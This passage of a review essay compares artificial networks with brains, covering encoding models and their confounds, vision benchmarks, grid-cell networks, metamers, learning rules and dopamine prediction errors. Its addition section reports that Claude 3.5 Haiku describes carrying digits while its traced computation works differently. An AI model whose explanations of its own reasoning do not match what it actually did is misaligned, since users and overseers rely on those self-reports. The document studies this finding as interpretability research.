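(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger λ keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the regression to fit noise. Researchers choose λ using part of the data, then test the fitted regression on held-out sentences. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels. Researchers repeat this for every layer and often report only the best layer's score.

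Even a perfect theory of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person's recordings differ somewhat when they read the same sentence twice. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach, based on how well repeated recordings, or recordings from different people, agree. If an encoding model reaches 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.40, its normalised score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Some researchers instead report variance explained, which squares both numbers. The model then explains 0.09 of the variance out of a possible 0.16, or 56%. The same result can therefore be reported as 75%, 56% or, without normalising, 9%.

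A high score shows that the activations contain information about the stimulus that also affects the recordings, and that a weighted sum can extract it. It doesn't show which information this is or how either system computed it, so inferring a shared mechanism from the score is the fallacy that Guest and Martin described. The regression can also give a large weight to a few useful activations and almost none to the others, so a network can score well even if most of its units correspond to nothing in the brain. The neuroscientist Kohitij Kar has developed a method for finding which parts of a network do match brain activity, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

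### The results that made the method popular

Encoding models of this kind first became prominent in research on vision. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area of the monkey brain. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly on the recordings. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), this result changed the field by suggesting that object recognition was the task that had shaped this part of the brain, and that engineers who built better recognition systems would also produce better models of vision.

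Brain-Score is an online leaderboard for comparing networks with the brain. Anyone can submit a network, and the organisers test it on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour. For the inferotemporal recordings, they reduce each layer's activations to a smaller set of numbers, use linear regression to predict the neurons' responses from those numbers, and keep the best layer's score.

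Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the approach to 43 language models and three existing sets of recordings. The recordings came from people in a scanner reading short passages a sentence at a time, patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain reading single sentences word by word, and people in a scanner listening to stories. GPT-2 XL scored best overall and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models better at predicting the next word tended to predict the recordings better. Even untrained models, with random weights, did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain", and that the transformer design itself might make computations more brain-like.

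Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King reached a similar but more qualified conclusion in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022). They compared many transformers, at successive stages of training, with fMRI recordings from about 100 people and magnetic-field recordings from 95. The match generally improved as the networks became better at predicting words from context. But the middle layers matched best, not the last ones, and late in training word prediction could keep improving without the match improving.

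### Shuffled sentences and simple features

The first serious problem was how researchers chose the test sentences. Brain recordings drift, so two scans taken seconds apart resemble each other for reasons that may be unrelated to the text. If a program shuffles all the sentences before dividing them, the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage may end up in the training data and the third in the test data. A regression can then do well by predicting that the third response will resemble its neighbours. Holding out whole passages, known as a contiguous split, prevents this.

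Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how much the choice of split matters for the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They built features with no linguistic content, which gave each passage its own code and made the codes of neighbouring sentences within a passage similar. By design, these features predict nothing with contiguous splits, but with shuffled splits they predicted the passage recordings better than GPT-2 XL did. They also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the two passage experiments and 62.7% in the other.

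Shuffling also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL best predicted the passage recordings. The early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The two rankings of layers were almost opposite, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. A researcher using shuffled splits to find which stage of the model most resembles the brain would have got the wrong answer.

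Feghhi and colleagues then asked what the model was predicting once they had fixed the splits. They began with a sentence's position in its passage and its length in words, and added richer features step by step. At each step they calculated the share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the simpler features already covered. For example, if the simple features explain 0.028 of the variance, GPT-2 XL alone explains 0.030, and the two together explain 0.034, then GPT-2 XL adds 0.006. That is 20% of its own 0.030, so the simple features cover the other 80%. The real figures for the passage dataset were:

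| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance covered, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding the meanings of single words, ignoring context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding which sense of a word applies | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Sentence position and sentence length alone accounted for 98.4% and 100% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in the brain recordings. Random weights carry information about length because the function inside each unit, a smooth version of the rectifier, turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average more than zero. Adding up the activations for all the words therefore gives a larger total for a longer sentence. They carry information about position because the model adds a distinct vector for each position in the text, which makes sentences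 at the same place in different passages look alike. These results remove most of the reason for thinking that the transformer design is brain-like before training.

The absolute scores were low too. With contiguous splits, the trained GPT-2 XL explained 3% to 4% of the variance in the passage recordings, before correction for noise. In the story recordings, it did not predict any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant would.

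Word position alone accounted for 81.6% of what the trained model explained in the electrode recordings. This result is harder to interpret, because activity at many of these electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Position could predict the activity because it correlates with that process. When a simple feature predicts a recording as well as a language model does, researchers can't use the recording to choose between them, but the simple feature isn't necessarily the cause of the activity.

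In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to 45 models, 36 of which Schrimpf and colleagues had tested. With contiguous splits, models that read only from left to right no longer consistently scored higher than those that also use later words, and the ranking of language models on one dataset was little help in predicting their ranking on another. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also disappeared, unless the comparison included simple models that give each word the same representation in every context. Those models did score lower, as Schrimpf and colleagues had found.

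The results also depend on how researchers combine a model's activations, since a scan covers a whole sentence but a model produces activations for each token. Many use only the last token's activations. With that method, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than two-way ones in 51.1% of the comparisons on the passage data. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed over all the tokens, the figure fell below 10%. The last token of these sentences is a full stop, and a left-to-right model has probably gathered more information about the sentence there than a two-way model has to.

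### What the critics did not show

The preprint of this work, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), concluded that theoretically interesting connections on the three datasets were "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase replied in *Open reviews* (2025). He fully accepted the point about shuffled splits, but worried that readers would take it as a criticism of the whole method. He checked some well-known studies, including Caucheteux and King's, and found that they had used contiguous splits or entirely separate test stories.

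Nastase also objected to the data, since the three datasets have only 10, 5 and 5 participants, and two of them use isolated sentences or short, artificial passages. Researchers have found the link between word prediction and brain scores in larger or richer datasets, so failing to find it in these three doesn't show that it is absent elsewhere. He also questioned the choice of voxels. Schrimpf and colleagues, and later their critics, kept only the voxels selected by the sentence-versus-nonword localiser. A voxel that responds strongly to every sentence passes this test but gives an encoding model little to predict, because the model is meant to predict differences in response between sentences.

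The published paper is more restrained than the preprint. It limits its conclusions to the three datasets, reports that only one of 28 studies using other data had shuffled its splits, and describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. Hadidi and colleagues also acknowledge that small, noisy datasets favor a few simple features over large models. The criticism therefore undermines a specific and influential set of results, but leaves open how much better language models do with hours of natural speech. Position can be a problem with natural speech too. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, found a position-dependent signal in the first 100 seconds of stories and dropped that period from their tests.

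In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) defends the match on other grounds. The correlations held when he reduced the number of activations and when he used different measures of similarity. He also ran the comparison on three transformers trained on different kinds of data, and concluded that the correlations depend on exposure to human language. When he removed explicit information about position, several models still scored above average, but part of the earlier objection remains because, as he suggests, they may have inferred position from the text.

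### One match, several explanations

Even with good data, researchers still need to ask why the match occurs. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used the kind of data that Nastase recommends, from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in a scanner. They tested 97 sets of activations from language models, translation models and simpler language-processing systems, measuring how well each set predicted the brain recordings and how well it predicted the next word. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85, which replicated the result behind the claim that the brain is a next-word predictor.

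They then tried other explanations on the same data. One was that some activations are more general, meaning they contain information useful for many language tasks. They measured this generality by testing how well each of the 97 sets could be converted into the others, and it correlated with brain scores at 0.86. Then they measured how well each set could be converted into the activations of a network that translates English into German. This correlated with brain scores at 0.78, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. The reasoning used to conclude that the brain predicts the next word would therefore also imply that it translates into German.

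All three correlations probably have a common cause. A network that predicts words, translates or does almost anything else with language has to learn grammar, topic and meaning, and the brain responds to these too. A good match is therefore likely whether or not the brain predicts words, so it is weak evidence that the brain does.

Antonello and Huth also looked for a case where the explanations predict different results. As text passes through the layers of GPT-2, the activations predict the next word steadily better. If the brain represents its own predictions of the next word, at least some voxels should match the last layer better than any other. In the smaller, 12-layer version of GPT-2, the ninth layer gave the best brain scores. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth explained no further variance anywhere in the cortex, while the ninth explained some variance that the twelfth did not.

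As Antonello and Huth acknowledge, this doesn't refute the idea that the brain predicts words. The brain may predict something more abstract than the next word, or fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect the predictions. Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used recordings with much finer time resolution than fMRI and found signals related to a word hundreds of milliseconds before the listener heard it. Antonello and Huth call this kind of test elegant but remain sceptical, because the brain's representation of the sentence so far will carry some information about the next word even if the brain isn't predicting it.

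Researchers can also test the match by changing it and seeing what happens to the network. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain recordings badly while still predicting words well on the same text. These models lost linguistic competence, particularly in tasks involving grammar and meaning, and the paper presents this as evidence that language models need to be aligned with the brain. The result counts against the idea that brain scores reflect only sentence length and position, since unlearning those should do little harm to grammar. But if the brain and the model have grammar and meaning in common, training the model to predict the brain badly will damage its handling of both, even if the two systems compute them differently.

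The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends treating networks as systems to perturb rather than as ready-made explanations of the brain. One of its examples is brain-tuning, which trains a language model to bring its activations closer to brain recordings made while people perform a natural task.

### Stronger vision models, weaker matches

For several years, vision networks that performed better were also better models of the brain, but Linsley and colleagues show that this trend then stopped. On the Brain-Score benchmark, networks predicted inferotemporal neurons increasingly well until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that point, the best of them explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best neural scores went down. If good performance forced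 a network towards the brain's solution, those scores should have kept rising.

Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, so it is hard to trace how its entries differ. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on hundreds of networks from a public library with standardised training, using recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. They found the same reversal. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Accuracy and the amount of training data were related to the neural score among the less accurate networks, but no feature the researchers examined explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

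Linsley and colleagues suggest that the newer networks recognise objects differently from people. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that they considered most useful for identifying the object. The researchers compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and the more accurate networks matched those maps less well. Some networks relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

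The decline isn't inevitable, since networks predicted the monkey neurons better when they were trained to classify images while also using the regions that people had marked. Changing the features changed the neural score, which is evidence that the choice of visual features affects it. The improvement came from human data, not from the recognition task alone. The earlier rise in brain scores may have been a stage that networks pass through, in which learning any sensible features makes them more like a visual system.

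Vision and language may differ here. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores for stories kept rising with the size of the language model, up to 30 billion weights. But many current models are larger, and a trend over one range of networks can reverse beyond it, as it did for vision. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also questions such rankings because they often fail to separate one model from another. It proposes a stricter comparison, in which a model must reproduce how each brain region's activity relates to that of every other region, not just one region's responses.

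### Grid cells and the choices built into a network

Researchers can also find a resemblance without regression, when individual units in a network behave like a known type of cell. Grid cells are the best-studied case. A grid cell fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose place cells each fire mostly at one or a few locations. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

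From 2018 onwards, several groups trained recurrent networks to perform path integration, in this case computing a simulated animal's position from its velocity. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) was one of the first reports that some units developed grid-like activity patterns. The networks had not been explicitly trained to produce these patterns, so it seemed that brains have grid cells because any system that learns path integration would develop them.

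Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this explanation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying choices that researchers usually fix, such as the type of recurrent network, the activation function, the random starting weights and the form in which the network reported its position. Most networks learned path integration, but only about a tenth of those had grid-like units, even when a single unit was enough to count. Learning path integration therefore doesn't generally produce grid cells.

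The form of the network's output had the greatest effect on whether grids appeared. They did not appear when the network gave its position as two coordinates. They also did not appear when the output was a set of simulated place cells, each with a plain bump of activity that was highest at one location and faded outwards. Grids appeared when the researcher surrounded each bump with a ring of suppression, but only if the widths of the bump and the ring lay in a narrow range.

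Mathematically, the most efficient way for a network to reproduce many such ringed bumps is to combine waves of a single wavelength, and the width of the bump determines that wavelength. Three of these waves crossing at 60 degrees add up to a triangular grid. So the researcher's choice of target in effect determines both the grid pattern and its spacing.

These choices also fit the biology poorly. Real place cells lack the required rings of suppression, often fire in more than one place, and have firing fields that vary in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic in these respects, the grids tended to vanish. Grid cells in animals come in several groups with different spacings, each roughly 1.4 times the next smallest, but the networks usually produced a single spacing that depended on the chosen bump.

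Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built one of the earlier models, objected that their published theory already predicted which targets would lead to grids, so thousands of failures with unsuitable targets didn't make the result fragile. The two sides largely agree on what the networks do, but disagree about whether the ringed target is a principled condition or an assumption added to get the desired pattern. A theory that predicts when grids appear does explain these networks. Explaining grid cells in animals also requires evidence that the brain trains its circuits towards something like that target, and the known place cells don't provide it.

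Schaeffer and colleagues continued to use networks to study grid cells. In 2023 they and others trained networks without a place-cell target, using requirements from theories of what a good code for space should do, and obtained grids with several spacings. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) also starts from an explicit constraint on how the network represents movement. The assumptions in such work are the hypothesis, so researchers can look for them in the brain.

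### Accurate predictions from the wrong dynamics

In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020), Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel found a related problem with models fitted directly to recordings. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to choose the model that best predicts data held back from training. Genkin and Engel asked whether this model also correctly describes how the data arose.

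The study used a type of model that is easy to interpret. The state of a group of neurons moves like a ball on a hilly landscape, rolling downhill while random noise pushes it about, and its position determines how often the neurons fire. A valley is a state in which activity tends to settle. A landscape with two valleys might represent a choice between two options, while a landscape with one slope might represent a steady drift, so the number of valleys is the scientific finding.

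Genkin and Engel generated artificial spikes from known landscapes, then fitted a flexible model to the spikes by gradient descent. The fitted landscape started out simple, came close to the true one, and then gradually acquired extra valleys that reflected random features of the sample. Its predictions of held-out spikes barely changed during this last stage. Many landscapes therefore predicted almost equally well, and the one with the best score often had valleys that the true landscape lacked.

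They addressed this by fitting the model separately to two halves of the data. A real valley should appear in both fits, while an accidental one will usually appear in only one. They increased the complexity of both landscapes together and stopped when the two began to differ. They also applied the method to spikes from the visual cortex of monkeys. The encoding models discussed above relate a finished network to a brain and don't infer a landscape, but the same problem affects any claim that a network has the brain's dynamics because it predicts the brain's activity best. The prediction score can be nearly the same whether or not the dynamics match.

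### Using networks to design experiments on brains

An encoding model can be useful without being right about the mechanism, because it can suggest stimuli that nobody would have thought to try. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed this in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). They recorded from V4, a middle stage of the visual system, while monkeys looked at ordinary images, and used a network to fit an encoding model to each recording site. Then, starting from an arbitrary image, a program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's predicted response at one site. The resulting images were strange textures and curves, unlike any photograph.

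When the monkeys saw these images, most of the targeted sites responded more strongly than they had to any of the ordinary images, typically by about 40%. In a harder version, the images were designed to raise the activity of one site while keeping the activity of the others low. This worked only partly, but it succeeded even for some sites that respond to the same part of the visual field. Such experiments test a model much harder than held-out photographs do, because the images lie well outside the range used to fit it. Synthesised stimuli can also expose differences between networks and people. Model metamers, for example, are equivalent to a natural image or sound for a network, but people often can't recognise them.

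Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar for language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model to predict the average response of each person's language areas from GPT-2 XL's internal activity. They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million other sentences by predicted response. From these they chose 250 predicted to produce a very strong response and 250 predicted to produce a very weak one, and showed them to three new people. The sentences predicted to produce strong responses did produce much stronger responses than the others.

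The design avoids some of the problems with the earlier scores. Every sentence had six words and stood alone, so neither length nor position in a passage could explain the difference. The test also used new people and new sentences. The result still doesn't show that GPT-2 XL processes sentences as the brain does, because the researchers changed what people read but didn't alter any part of the model or the brain.

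The experiment did produce a clearer description of the brain's response. Plain sentences such as "We were sitting on the couch" caused little activity, while odd ones such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular" caused a great deal. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended mainly on how surprising the words were and how well formed the sentence was. The strongest responses came from sentences that were unusual but still had enough structure for a reader to try to make sense of them. The encoding model identified these sentences without anyone having to guess what made the response strong, although someone might have guessed it and ranked the sentences by surprise instead.

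## Comparing the mechanisms directly

A network's activity can predict brain recordings even if the two systems work differently. But researchers understand a few abilities and components well enough to compare the mechanisms directly. Most of these comparisons have found large differences, even where the network and the brain give the same answer or their components share a name. The best evidence of a common mechanism comes from research on reward, with some from research on vision.

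### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add numbers such as 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9, so the answer is 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the same answer.

The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced their method, which relies on a "replacement model" trained to imitate the blocks of units that process each text position. The replacement model has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how one feature influenced another during a calculation, then changed features in the original model to check their findings.

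Claude added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path used features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and produced a rough estimate near 92. The other path computed only the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". If the rough estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Like most people, the model has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but the traced paths don't include a step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it still described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add through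 backpropagation, and that nothing required its explanation to match its method.

The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year, because volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good causal evidence that the feature looks up the last digit of the sum.

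The traced account may still be incomplete. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, the method doesn't explain what determines which information attention moves, and the researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Research on other models supports the general picture. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three models represent numbers on a helix. One coordinate increases with the size of the number, while others repeat at fixed intervals. Those that repeat every 10 identify the last digit.

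We can't tell this method from the one taught in schools by looking at correct answers, or even at some mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and a model whose rough estimate was ten too low would too.

### Two meanings of attention

To decide how much each position in a text takes from the others, a transformer's attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what a position is looking for, the key describes what a position offers, and the value is the information it passes on. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the calculation is

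softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each key. Take the second token in a two-token text, with the query (2, 0, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 0, 1, 1) for the first token and (1, 1, 0, 0) for the second. Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding up the products gives scores of 4 and 2. Here d is 4, so dividing by √d gives 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1:

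e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27

If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (7.3, 2.7), so most of the information comes from the first token. Without the division by √d, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.73 and 0.27. Vectors with more dimensions tend to produce larger scores, and the division keeps those scores from putting nearly all the weight on one token.

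Psychologists use the word "attention" differently from machine-learning researchers. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines it as the ability to control limited computational resources flexibly, and notes that its relationship to the machine-learning tool is not always clear. A person following one voice at a party, for example, takes in little of what others are saying. Moran and Desimone (1985), in *Selective Attention Gates Visual Processing in the Extrastriate Cortex*, found a neural counterpart to this selectivity in monkeys. They placed two bars where the same neuron could respond to both, but only one was of a kind that excited it. When the monkey attended to the other bar, the neuron's response fell sharply, even though the picture had not changed.

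Human and transformer attention are similar in that an input's influence depends on context, and more weight for one input means less for another. But the weights in a transformer divide up a sum, not a scarce resource. The model calculates a key and a value for every token, however little weight the token will get. Each layer also has many attention heads, which do this calculation separately with their own matrices, so one head can ignore a word while another uses it. *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems* makes the same distinction, noting that psychologists explain human attention by limited resources, but machine-learning systems don't necessarily share those limits.

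The difference affects which experiments are worth running. Human attention has well-known failures, such as missing a second target that appears soon after the first, and psychologists often attribute them to limited capacity. The shared name "attention" is no reason to expect the same failures in a transformer. Anyone who predicts them has to identify a limited resource in the model that could cause them.

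### How synapses and weights change

Backpropagation needs information that a synapse doesn't obviously have. It calculates the error term of a unit in an early layer from the units that come after it:

error of unit = slope of its function × (weight₁ × error₁ + weight₂ × error₂ + …)

Suppose a unit with a slope of 1 feeds two later units through weights of 0.5 and −2, and the later units have error terms of 0.4 and 0.05. The first unit's error term is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the second weight were 2 instead of −2, the first unit's error term would be 0.3. The correct change to that unit's incoming weights therefore depends on the exact strengths of later connections.

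A synapse changes mainly in response to what happens near it, including the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals such as dopamine. Backpropagation also needs error information from later layers. Francis Crick argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that if the brain used backpropagation literally, information would have to travel quickly backwards along the axon, and there was no sign that it did. A separate set of neurons could carry the errors back, but their connections would somehow have to match the strengths of the forward ones.

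Theorists have since weakened the second part of the objection. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that feedback connections with fixed, random strengths can train a network, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. But *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov and colleagues, 2018) found that this method and several like it did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

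Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagation and the brain*, proposed that the brain might approximate backpropagation without sending error terms. Feedback from higher areas would nudge a neuron's activity towards a better value, and its synapses would learn from the difference. If feedback raised a neuron's activity from 0.7 to 0.8, the 0.1 difference would serve as the error. Cortex has many feedback connections, so the proposal is anatomically plausible, but in 2020 there was little direct evidence for it.

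Experiments have begun to test whether the brain has the components that backpropagation needs. In a 2023 preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to rotate an image on a screen by changing the activity of a few chosen neurons. Some of these neurons turned the image towards the target and others away from it. Signals in the cells' outer dendrites carried information about reward and error, and their sign depended on which way the cell turned the image. The mice therefore had learning signals that differed from cell to cell, as backpropagation requires. Many other learning rules require this too, so the result counts mainly against theories in which every neuron receives the same signal.

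Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, found that as mice learned to press a lever, synapses on different branches of the same neuron changed strength according to different rules. On one set of branches, synapses grew stronger when they were active together with their neighbours. On another, they grew stronger when they were active as the whole cell fired. In a standard network, by contrast, one rule updates all of a unit's weights. These findings don't rule out that the brain achieves something close to gradient descent, but they make it unlikely that the individual steps are those of backpropagation.

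### The complexity of a single neuron

Differences between branches are also relevant to whether a unit is a fair simplification of a neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex. They trained networks to predict the simulated neuron's spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the signals arriving at its synapses. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict the spikes accurately.

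The network needed more than one hidden layer mainly because of one type of receptor in the simulated neuron, the NMDA receptor, which lets current into the cell only when neurotransmitter is present and the membrane around it is already excited. The effect of one input therefore depends on nearby inputs, so a branch can respond to a combination of inputs in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. With these receptors removed from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

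The figure of five to eight layers reflects how hard it is to build this behaviour out of simple units. It doesn't mean that a neuron contains those layers, and other building blocks give a different answer. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulation with a compact model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable values, largely by giving it memories that fade at different speeds. Cao and Yamins's objection to a seven-layer imitation, that its layers don't correspond to parts of the cell, applies here too. But the experiment shows that counting neurons and units is a poor way to compare the size of a brain with that of a network.

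### Images that only the network finds equivalent

To recognise a cat in any pose, a visual system has to discard many differences between images. A network and a person could both label photographs correctly but discard different information. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) using metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a system.

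For example, a unit that adds two pixels gives 1 for the values 0.2 and 0.8, and also for 0.5 and 0.5. If the next layer receives only this sum, all later layers respond identically to the two images. To find such cases in real networks, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations at one stage in response to a natural image. They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Because activity in these networks passes only forwards, the later stages matched as well, and the network gave both images the same label.

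People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from a network's early stages, but their accuracy was close to chance for those made from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the initial experiments. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result when listeners had to pick the word from 793 options. Some of the vision networks had ranked at the top of Brain-Score. Across the wider set of networks the researchers tested, brain scores were only weakly related to how recognisable the metamers were, and no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests.

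Networks trained without labels showed the same mismatch, so training with labels cannot be the only cause. Training networks to rely less on texture did not reduce it. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, made the metamers considerably easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still much harder to recognise than natural images.

In one comparison of two modified networks, copying a known feature of the brain was a less effective design choice than correcting an engineering fault. One network had a fixed first block that imitated the primary visual cortex. The other had filters that prevent aliasing, a distortion that occurs when a system samples fine detail too coarsely. Both resisted misleading alterations about equally well, but the network with the filters had much more recognisable metamers.

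Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, and their accuracy correlated closely with people's. Much of what each network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, rather than a general difference between machines and people. Each person's visual system may also have peculiarities. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because changes to training and design reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people lack such peculiarities, and nobody can yet measure a brain's activity completely enough to make metamers for it.

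The test is more useful for rejecting a model than for confirming one. A network that copied its input would pass, since its metamers would look just like the originals. The networks in the study date from 2023 or earlier, but *MAME*, a 2026 paper on finding metamers with human feedback, still describes significant divergences between people and advanced networks.

### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

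The strongest case for a shared mechanism concerns an algorithm, temporal-difference learning, and not the inner workings of any particular network. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. It learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V(t) is the total future reward predicted at that time, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards, and δ is the prediction error. The algorithm raises the prediction when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative, so it can learn at every moment without waiting for the final outcome.

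Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. The errors are:

| Situation | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before any learning | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Light comes on after learning | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this pattern with recordings from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, although nothing in the room marked that moment.

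Data on how animals learn inspired the algorithm, so its agreement with animal behaviour was to be expected and is weak evidence. One such behaviour is blocking, in which a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound added later. The algorithm's agreement with the firing of individual neurons is stronger evidence, because the data that inspired it did not include neuron firing. Schultz and colleagues also set out what a brain would need to use such a signal: a measure of reward, a measure of how the prediction is changing, a place to add the two, and a route for sending the result to the synapses that store the prediction. Researchers can test each of these claims about parts and connections separately.

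Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, tested whether dopamine prediction errors cause learning. They repeated the blocking experiment in rats but used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, which created an artificial error. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would normally have ignored. This is evidence that dopamine activity can cause learning, which a correlation between dopamine and reward could not establish.

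In its usual form, the algorithm also predicts that the error moves gradually backwards in time during training, from the juice to the light, rather than jumping between them. Researchers failed to see this shift for years, until *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error in machine learning* (Amo et al., 2022) reported it in mice. The shift is good evidence because it has no obvious benefit for the animal and many other accounts of reward would not predict it.

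The dopamine account still has critics. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its probable cause. When they gave mice rewards at random times, the dopamine response to each reward grew with experience, but by their reasoning a prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk. Qian and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between trials and found that temporal-difference learning predicted the results better than Jeong and colleagues' account, provided the model represented the time between trials suitably.

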